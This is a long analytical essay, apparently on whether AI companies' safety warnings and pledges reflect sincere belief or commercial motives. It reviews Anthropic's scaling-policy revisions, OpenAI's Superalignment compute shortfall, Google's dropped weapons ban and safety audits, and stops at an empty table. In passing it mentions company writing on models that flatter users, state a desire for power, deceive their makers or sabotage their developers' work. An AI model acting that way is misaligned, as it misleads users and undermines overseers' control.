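Poll questions can explain AI executives' warnings of danger in only a few words. Columnists, officials and campaigners have more space, and some specify what they think the companies gain from the warnings. They often say "marketing" when they are accusing the companies of something else.

### GPT-2 and the extinction statement

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version and said people might use the full model to produce misleading text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Some machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of courting publicity, since journalists had tried the model before other scientists could examine it. The early press access was a fair reason to suspect that OpenAI wanted attention, but a weaker reason to suspect that it wanted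 sales, because it had no customers for the model.

By 2023 it had plenty of customers. In May of that year the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives and researchers signed, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* collected the hostile reactions:

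- Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch observed that the executives were happy to talk together about extinction and much less willing to discuss harms their tools were already causing. Émile Torres, a historian of human extinction, made the same complaint.
- Robert Bateman, a technology writer, pointed out that Altman had recently talked of leaving the European market over proposed rules on disclosing training data.
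- Brian Merchant of the Los Angeles Times had argued in April that OpenAI would profit by convincing companies that they needed its products to survive a coming upheaval.

Bateman's evidence is the most useful because it compares what Altman said with how he responded to an actual rule. The silence that Lomas and Torres noticed could come from a wish to avoid liability, but someone who sincerely thought AI might end humanity would also worry more about that than about biased software. Merchant was describing firms' fear of their competitors, which may lead them to buy a chatbot subscription, whereas fear of extinction gives them no reason to buy one because it wouldn't protect them.

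*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) later expanded these complaints into a full account of 2023. Kayser-Bril writes for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. He says politicians were working on documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union's AI Act threatened profits. Talk of future catastrophe, he argues, made those problems look small and suggested that only the companies could control their systems. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 but that none of them observed it. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction statement, and a few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken the Act.

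Kayser-Bril bases his account on a sequence of events and on the precedent that, he says, Musk set by promoting the hyperloop, a theoretical transport system, to block a Californian railway. He acknowledges that he has no internal document, and guesses that executives noticed the power of the story without ever agreeing on a plan. The outcome also fits his account imperfectly, because the final Act placed extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, even though the alleged campaign was meant to distract legislators from regulating them.

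### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay describing advanced AI as "more akin to something grown than something made". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused him of "regulatory capture" by "fear-mongering".

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this a convenient line for the White House and some of Anthropic's competitors. Drawing on years of weighing corporate claims, he judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking. He and Sacks were both judging character, and neither offered documents.

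In a public statement a few days later, Amodei replied that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers. He added that the Californian safety law his company had supported exempted firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue. If the exemption works, the law would not harm the start-ups Sacks had in mind, but it could still burden large rivals more than Anthropic.

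Albergotti also quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety who objects to Anthropic even though he thinks its employees are sincere. In what amounts to a charge of safety-washing without dishonesty, he argues that by building AI in the name of safety, Anthropic makes the problem look solvable, and so makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

### Warnings before the share sales

In early June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that it had confidentially filed preliminary papers for a share sale. That month both also discussed recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems could design and train their successors with little human help. Anthropic called it plausible but uncertain, while OpenAI treated it as a goal and expected to reach it by March 2028. Both suggested that the world might need a way to slow development. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared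 the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Daily Sabah reported several explanations, which differ more than they first appear to:

- Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, said the talk of a slowdown came across as "pre-IPO marketing" meant to address a public backlash. Despite the word, this is closer to safety-washing than to the marketing explanation, since a company trying to calm people gains little by frightening them.
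- Sacks repeated that Anthropic wanted regulation in order to sideline competitors, and the French researcher Yann LeCun made similar arguments. LeCun was previously chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave away models that strict rules might have restricted, so his accusation suited his employer too.
- Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, said that the real danger lay in the present, in job losses, surveillance and concentrated power. This is a view about priorities. It becomes a profit-motive explanation only if one adds that the companies discuss the future in order to avoid those subjects.

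The main evidence for Marcus's reading was timing, which is weak when companies raise money almost continuously. OpenAI closed a funding round in March, filed its papers in June and raised more in November, so a critic could find a financial event near almost any warning. Quartz had said that an earlier essay by Amodei read as a "positioning statement" before either company filed. The idea of a slowdown was also not new, as OpenAI had been asking for an international authority since 2023.

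The proposals required little sacrifice from the developers. Anthropic favoured a pause only if no competitor used it to get ahead, and few people expected that condition to be met soon.

### The reception of "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that his colleagues understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as responsible. Days later, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models.

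Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) distinguishes what the CEO's essay proposed from what it promised. Anthropic committed on its own to let independent evaluators work inside the company and publish their findings without its editorial control. Slowing down depended on others, because companies in democratic countries would have to coordinate, with an antitrust exemption from the US government, and democracies would then have to negotiate with authoritarian states.

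Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that readers' explanations of Amodei's plan ranged from a ploy ahead of the share sale to a sincere but far too timid proposal. He takes Amodei at his word, reasoning that one can find flaws in the plan without questioning Amodei's motives.

The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) examined what the companies stood to gain from their warnings. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, thought they were courting investors and building a "moat" against smaller competitors while citing safety as the reason. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracted from uses of AI that already kill people in war. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, noticed that the companies were not asking for more oversight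 from that centre and wanted to choose their own evaluators. Stosz's observation can be checked against the companies' proposals, whereas Rolfes was guessing at their motives. In reply, Anthropic said it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine. He objected that a handful of companies were racing for market share and investors' cash, and that Amodei's company was winning. In a companion note, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he remarked that Amodei was very concerned but not concerned enough to delay the share sale.

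Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because, given the safety news, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* called this a "cheeky dig" at Anthropic and noted that OpenAI had already suggested it wouldn't be ready until the following year. A delay that would have happened anyway is weak evidence of concern, so Karpf's test works only for a company that was otherwise ready to sell shares.

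Observers also disagreed about whether the warnings would help Anthropic's IPO. Rolfes thought caution would attract investors, but the Hindustan Times article said that the underwriters might lower the valuation or postpone the listing. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* treated Coxon's warning as a burden on the company. A marketing explanation of Amodei's essay assumes that he expected a gain, but in September a gain was far from obvious.

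Some explanations did not involve profit. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) attributed the publicity around Coxon's resignation to an apparently coordinated effort by people who share a set of futurist ideologies. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

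### The MisAnthropic statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself calls dangerous. It also says that Anthropic uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" but has weakened its pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The statement charges Anthropic with safety-washing and something like regulatory capture, but not with inventing or exaggerating the danger.

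The evidence came mostly from people connected with the statement. Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed it, told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about self-improvement and boast to investors that it is their "competitive advantage". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists the other grounds, including the removal in February of a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and alleged attempts to weaken bills in California and New York. Whether those charges are true depends on what the pledges and bills say. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement attacks the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models.

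At least 80 people signed, and they disagreed with one another. Dellinger (2026) notes in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* that the signatories include both Torres and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible and whom Torres has long criticised. Verdon worries that Anthropic will use regulation to lock other developers into safety requirements. Other signatories think all developers have too few such requirements.

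Some signatories had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor, although he left in 2025 and now invests in safety research.

### The case that the warnings are sincere

Fears that AI could be catastrophic predate OpenAI and Anthropic. *Racing to the Precipice*, which models teams cutting safety to win a race to build AI, appeared in 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded and eight before Anthropic. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He could not have been advertising a product, because nobody had built one yet. Kayser-Bril is right that a 2016 US government report and a 2021 European Commission document do not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but that shows when officials took up the idea, which researchers had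 discussed much earlier.

People who gain nothing from the companies' sales are also afraid. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed the extinction statement, and Hinton left Google that month so that he could speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over similar concerns. He told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was dissipating political will that could have done some good, so he accepts the danger and distrusts the companies. Tegmark and several other signatories of the MisAnthropic statement also hold both views, and they tried to spoil Anthropic's share sale partly because they believe what the company says about AI.

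Businesses rarely advertise that their products might kill everyone. Kayser-Bril himself describes cigarette executives meeting in New York in 1953 and deciding to call for more research, and he says that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. Much of the AI industry also plays down the dangers of its products. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Trump in September that there had been too much alarmism, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has dismissed fears of extinction for years. If alarm helped sell AI, both men would have had a commercial reason to encourage it.

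Kayser-Bril sees the contrast with tobacco as a sign of a new and cleverer strategy. He has to explain why AI companies would abandon a method that, by his account, worked for every industry that tried it. Meta and YouTube still use that method in lawsuits over addictive design. One possible answer is that a model's skill at hacking makes it more dangerous but also helps sell it, whereas a deadlier cigarette is no better to smoke. That answer does not explain warnings that a company may lose control of its product.

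A critic could also reply that different messages suit different companies. Anthropic sells to businesses that want reliable models, so it may profit from a reputation for worrying about AI's risks, while Nvidia does best when everybody buys chips. This is plausible, but it replaces the general claim that fear sells AI with a claim about one company's customers.

The timing also fits poorly with the marketing explanation. In October 2024, when Anthropic was much smaller and needed investors, Amodei published a long essay about how much good AI could do. Altman said in November 2023 that he did not expect humanity to go extinct, and his main essay of 2024 did not mention extinction. Anyone who attributes the alarm of 2026 to a need for capital would have to explain why the same need produced optimism two years earlier.

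In October 2026, Amodei added an argument by listing actions that he says cost the company money, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled firms. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, from thezvi's newsletter, reproduces the list. Amodei concedes that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each action.

### Sincere beliefs that pay

The best reply to these explanations starts from the premise that the executives mean what they say. In a hypothetical example, 100 researchers each consider founding an AI company, and 30 of them fear the technology. Twenty of the 30 decide that nobody should build it and find other work. The other ten decide that careful people should build it first. Investors can choose only among those ten and the 70 who were never afraid. Every fearful founder who gets funding will sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and that their own company should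 lead.

Coxon's description of his colleagues matches this pattern. The Week's *Anthropic*, a digest of press commentary, quotes Jasmine Sun of The New York Times as saying Amodei strongly believes that powerful AI might destroy humanity and that survival depends on his company building superintelligence before less responsible competitors do. The second belief is very convenient for a company that needs to raise capital.

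A company's financial interests can also affect which sincere beliefs the public hears. Its press office may promote one employee's fear of rogue AI and ignore a colleague's fear of job losses. The Associated Press reported that the companies used Coxon's resignation to highlight their own safety work. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* suggests that cynical marketing and the pleasure of feeling important may motivate the warnings, allows that the alarmists may believe what they say, and argues that the warnings mainly teach the public to accept AI as inevitable.

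These arguments weaken the defence based on sincerity, but they also depart from the strict profit-motive explanation, because an executive who believed the warning might well have given it without the money. They are hard to test, too, though it would help to know whether investors favoured fearful founders over confident ones with equally good technology. Meta's rise under Zuckerberg suggests that founders do not need to be fearful to succeed.

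### Opposite acts with the same explanation

Critics have attributed opposite actions by AI companies to commercial motives. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, for example, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the company was shedding a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

| Act and explanation | Opposite act and explanation | Same critic? |
| --- | --- | --- |
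| Withholding Mythos: publicity before a share sale (a Straits Times column) | Racing ahead with new models: market share and investors' cash (Karpf) | No |
| Supporting regulation: it sidelines competitors (Sacks) | Heading off regulation: the AI Act threatened profits (Kayser-Bril) | No |
| Making a safety pledge: a veneer for marketing (Khlaaf) | Dropping the pledge: Anthropic sheds the veneer (Khlaaf) | Yes |
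| Playing down danger: tobacco firms wanted to avoid regulation (Kayser-Bril) | Stressing danger: AI companies want to avoid regulation (Kayser-Bril) | Yes, about different industries |

In the first two rows, Sacks and Kayser-Bril disagree about what AI companies want from legislators. Neither contradicts himself, but at most one of them can be right about the same company and the same law, so it is a mistake to combine their accusations and conclude that profit explains everything.

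Khlaaf's two remarks are also compatible. A company might advertise a pledge while it is easy to keep and drop it when it becomes a burden. If so, Anthropic would keep the pledges that still barely constrain it and abandon the ones that hold it back.

### What the companies write about safety

Most of this commentary relies on a few memorable statements. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) is more systematic. The researchers searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", took the top 25 results for each company, and filtered them for relevance. Their final set contained 75 documents, collected by July 2025. Two of the researchers coded samples independently and compared the results to develop a list of themes, which one of them then applied to the whole set.

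They found that the companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, users and governments, but rarely said who would answer for actual harm. The companies presented themselves as expert stewards, compared AI to nuclear power and aviation, and welcomed regulation if it was, in Anthropic's word, "surgical". These findings fit the suspicion that safety talk builds the companies' authority and keeps regulation light.

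Other findings fit the simpler accusations less well. The documents covered bias, misinformation and misuse as well as catastrophe, so the companies had not stopped discussing present harms, though the study doesn't measure how much space each topic received. The companies also described defects that pure advertising would be expected to omit. Anthropic wrote about models that flatter users or state a desire for power, and Google wrote about models that might deceive their makers.

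The method cannot determine the companies' motives. De and colleagues set out to examine how language maintains power, and they interpreted the texts in that light. They had no comparison group, such as safety documents by universities, to show which habits are peculiar to companies that sell products. They also excluded marketing material as irrelevant to safety, although that is where a marketing explanation would most need checking.

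### Why commentary cannot show how common a view is

De and colleagues analysed companies' own writing and did not count criticism of them. Counting published accusations would not show how many people share them, because journalists look for critics and seldom interview someone who finds a warning unremarkable. The Associated Press built its article around the question of what the companies had to gain, which invites answers about gain. Other outlets reprint such articles, so one analyst's remark can seem to come from many people.

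Signatures are also a poor measure of agreement. According to Dellinger, Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for openly available models, believes that Anthropic is seeking power but found the MisAnthropic statement too strong to sign. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that many safety groups privately agreed with it but stayed silent for fear of losing future funding. If he is right, more people agree with the statement than the 80 who signed it. But the statement makes several accusations, and someone who signed because of the weakened pledges may not believe the one about regulation. Nobody knows how many people saw the statement and rejected it.

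## Safety pledges compared with later conduct

The MisAnthropic statement accused Anthropic of weakening its pledges. Readers can test that charge by comparing old and new documents, whereas they can't test a guess about motives this way. But a few weakened pledges are poor evidence about a company's reliability unless someone also counts the pledges it kept. Audits do this by scoring every promise in a set.

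### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy the model.

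In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own published material showed that it had done what it promised by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76 per cent, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

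OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83 per cent. Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. The average was 53 per cent, and Apple came last with 13 per cent.

A low score can mean that a company broke its promise or only that it didn't disclose what it had done, because companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments. They have the strongest reason to withhold details about the security of model weights, since a detailed description could help an attacker. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment. (Wang and colleagues give its average score as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the lower figure fits the company scores they report.) Companies have less reason to be secretive about bug bounties, the rewards they offer outsiders for reporting flaws, because outsiders need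 to know about a bounty to respond to it. The average score for bug bounties was 34 per cent.

The scoring was generous in other ways. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

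A profit-motive explanation would predict some of the results. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. Other results are harder to explain by a desire for sales. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a US government institute test their models.

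The audit can't show whether the commitments changed companies' conduct. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already matched the commitments more closely. If so, their higher scores may partly reflect things they would have done without signing.

### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

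At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework defining what level of risk the company would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 12 companies that have published frameworks of this kind, including Anthropic, which published the first one before the summit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Z.ai, a Chinese developer that signed in Seoul under the name Zhipu, still had no published framework two years after the summit. The institute also urged Mistral, a French signatory, to publish a full one.

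Companies have been less willing to keep their pledges to pause. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. The same four companies received the Index's four highest grades.

The Index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each company in each area after reading evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June 2026. They could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows scores overall and for two of the six areas, on a scale where 4 is an A.

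| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score, July 2025 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | not graded | D | F |
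| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | D- | F |

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. In 2023 it published the open letter calling for a moratorium on more powerful models, and its chair, Max Tegmark, later signed the MisAnthropic statement. The institute says it wants the Index to put "reputational pressure" on companies, because competition may reward profits over safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the graders share the institute's concerns about advanced AI.

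Graders with these views might be too harsh on the whole industry. They might also favour companies that write a lot about catastrophe, since one of the institute's complaints about Mistral is that its leaders play down such risks. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises developers who let customers download models and add their own safety controls. Several low-scoring companies do release models this way, but four of the bottom five also did not answer the institute's survey, so the graders had less information about them.

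According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed how 12 companies managed risk in 2025 and also ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, though it judged every company weak or very weak. This gives some support to the order of the top two.

The Index's graders compare companies' conduct with their own idea of good practice, not with what the companies pledged, so a company that did a lot for safety would score well even if it had pledged nothing. Anthropic's score hardly changed in the year it dropped its pledge to pause, even though the graders criticised the decision. The indicators also changed between editions, so small differences from the 2025 scores mean little.

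### Four explanations for a changed pledge

A company may abandon a pledge because it wants to make more money, fears losing ground to rivals, has changed its mind about the risks, or can't do what it promised. These explanations predict different things about when the pledge changes and what replaces it.

| Explanation | When the company would change the pledge | What it would put in its place |
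| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit | When keeping it begins to cost sales, or a new contract becomes available | Something cheap, or nothing |
| Fear of losing ground to rivals | When rivals catch up or drop similar pledges | A promise that depends on what rivals do |
| Changed beliefs about risk | After new evidence, whatever the pledge costs | Precautions against whatever it now fears |
| A pledge that could not be carried out | When it tries to carry the pledge out | The nearest promise it can keep |

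The profit motive and fear of rivals are hard to tell apart because a company that falls behind usually loses money. In the race model, teams cut safety because they minded losing, regardless of why they minded. The two explanations differ most when a company has a comfortable lead, because a company that only feared its rivals could then slow down, while one that wanted profit would still be eager to sell.

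### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received close to the computing power OpenAI had promised. A team member said the company often refused requests for even a fraction of it, according to OODA Loop. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI folded the team into its other research, as Goldman (2024) reported. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. That August, Sam Altman restated the promise as at least 20 per cent of computing resources for safety work across the whole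 company.

OpenAI's original promise was vague enough to be difficult to break. One of Fortune's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant "20% each year for four years", 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 per cent. If the promised and actual percentages refer to the same total, OpenAI was on schedule under the last of these readings when it dissolved the team.

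A change of belief about risk does not explain the shortfall well, because the sources said the team never got its share of computing power, rather than losing it after new evidence came in. OpenAI could also have kept the promise, since it concerned computing power the company had already secured.

When Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a line Fortune later quoted. He knew the company well, but he had just lost an argument with its leaders. A company afraid that Google would overtake it might have refused the same requests in order to train its next model sooner. Internal politics may also have played a part, because Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023.

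Altman's new version of the promise was easier to keep because safety work across the whole company could include things any commercial chatbot needs, such as filters for offensive content. The Superalignment team, by contrast, was preparing for systems that did not yet exist. Either the profit motive or fear of rivals would lead a company to prefer the broader wording.

### Google's weapons pledge

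Google adopted a set of AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Later that year, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary certifications.

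In February 2025 Google removed the list. The new principles promise human oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with international law and human rights, but they don't rule out weapons. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior executives, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

Google could have kept the pledge it dropped, since a company can always refrain from building weapons. The timing is consistent with both a profit motive and fear of rivals. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, and defence contracts were available to companies that did.

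In effect, the executives say they changed their minds about world politics rather than the dangers of AI. They could be sincere, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made many people more willing to work with the armed forces of democracies, and a large company may take years to change a policy.

But their explanation does not fully account for the new wording. If Google only wanted to help democracies, it could have exempted their governments and kept the ban for everyone else. Their explanation also doesn't show why Google had to do the work itself when other American companies were already willing. A wish to compete for contracts explains both. Google may still have had practical reasons for a general rule, since export laws already limit what it can sell to hostile governments.

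### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional promises, in September 2023. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready.

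Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The old promise was weaker than many people believed. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals had weaker ones, but under version 3.0 it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

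Anthropic's main stated reason for rolling back its safety pledge is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that promising to act alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Anthropic (2026) also cites slow progress on government regulation, ambiguous tests of what models can do, and future safeguards that one company might be unable to achieve alone.

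The last of these reasons explains only part of the change. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise such security. But the old policy already required a pause if safeguards weren't ready, and Anthropic was able to pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic. He thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to do that alone.

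He also says that he pushed for the change because his opinion of binding promises had changed, not because he had come to see current models as more dangerous or had just realised that strong regulation was unlikely. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could be extremely expensive, which gave the company a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Some of the other revisions also look like changes of mind, such as a new section on AI systems that might sabotage the company's work. Still, a new view of how to write policies doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic dropped its most expensive promise just as it expected to have to keep it.

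A profit motive does explain that timing. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and it kept the safeguards it had already paid for. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader was astonished that such a long discussion of the change didn't mention how rich Anthropic's leaders would become when the company sold shares. But a company afraid of less careful rivals would have acted at the same time.

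The new promises fit fear of rivals somewhat better. Anthropic says it will still delay development and release in two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer had a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It would then wait until its own precautions were at least as good.

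A company interested only in profit would have little reason to promise a delay while it was ahead, when its product would face the least competition. But Anthropic may give up very little profit by making this promise, because it decides whether the conditions for a delay are met, and in a close race they may never be met.

Anthropic also promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether the benefits justify them. The company could be embarrassed if it had to admit in a report that it was selling a dangerous model. But outside reviewers have to examine a report only if it covers an exceptionally capable model and omits important information. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic will otherwise be "grading its own homework". They disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, mainly because they thought these reports and a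 new public list of safety goals would make the company more transparent. They were less worried than others about the loss of the promise to pause, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

Another possible explanation is pressure from the US Department of Defense, which was in dispute with Anthropic at the time. Enterprise AI World's headline linked the change to the department's threats. But Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for about a year, and Anthropic has a separate policy that covers most questions about how customers may use its models.

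Thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke a promise. The answer depends on whether Anthropic had presented the policy as binding. A commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it was. Karnofsky writes in the post that the company could always revise the policy, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was binding. If staff used the policy to reassure people who would have objected to its exceptions, the charge of safety-washing has some merit, even if Anthropic sincerely meant every version.

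A company that drops a promise to pause may still pause. OpenAI, which had also weakened its pledge, stopped training its most advanced models in September 2026.

### Pledges that companies kept

Anthropic kept the most demanding promise its old policy had yet required it to carry out. In May 2025 it could no longer show that its newest models were too weak to help someone make chemical or biological weapons, so it introduced the stricter safeguards known as ASL-3, which include software that blocks dangerous requests and answers. According to Karnofsky, the evidence of danger was ambiguous and remained so nine months later. A company that wanted to delay could have used that ambiguity as an excuse.

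Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to misuse without the policy. He says the work required cooperation from many departments and annoyed customers whose harmless requests the software blocked. He worked on the policy, so he has an interest in thinking it mattered, but he doubts whether the result was worth the effort. Anthropic called the cost reasonable, and some business customers may have welcomed the safeguards. Keeping this promise is therefore moderate evidence that the company would accept some losses for safety.

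Anthropic also made the promise easier to keep on 14 May 2025, when it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against model theft by sophisticated employees. It argued that so few people could carry out such a theft that they hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but anyone counting kept promises would have to decide whether to count this one in full.

In June 2025, two watchdog groups questioned OpenAI's leadership and commitment to safety in "The OpenAI Files", a collection of legal documents, press reports and insiders' accounts (Fortune, 2025). Less than two months later, Wang and colleagues ranked OpenAI first of 16 companies for keeping its White House commitments. Both assessments could be accurate. The watchdog groups were looking for failings, while the researchers gave credit for published evidence of a company's actions and did not use leaks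 or press reports.

A list of failings can also hide large differences between companies. OpenAI missed 5 of Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators and Apple missed 26, but listing five missed commitments for each would make them look equally unreliable.

The three changed pledges are well known because they changed, so they can't show how often AI companies keep their pledges. Lists of kept promises have the opposite problem, because companies choose what to publicise and many of the promises they keep require little sacrifice. To find out how often companies keep their pledges, someone would have to record every pledge when it is made, estimate what the company would have to give up to keep it, and check later whether the situation it was meant for ever arose. Anthropic's old promise to pause would still be hard to classify, because the company withdrew the promise before it had to either pause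 or break it.

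## Lobbying and political spending

Unlike a voluntary pledge, a law also binds a company's competitors, and the company cannot withdraw it. Lobbying is therefore a good test of the regulatory-capture explanation, which predicts that large developers will support rules that burden smaller rivals and resist rules that bind themselves. A company that merely disliked regulation would resist both. One that wanted strong rules for safety would accept a heavy burden on itself even if smaller rivals escaped it.

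### Who pays under each law

Lawmakers usually decide which developers to cover by looking at revenue, training costs or the number of calculations used to train a model.

| Measure | Main requirements | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
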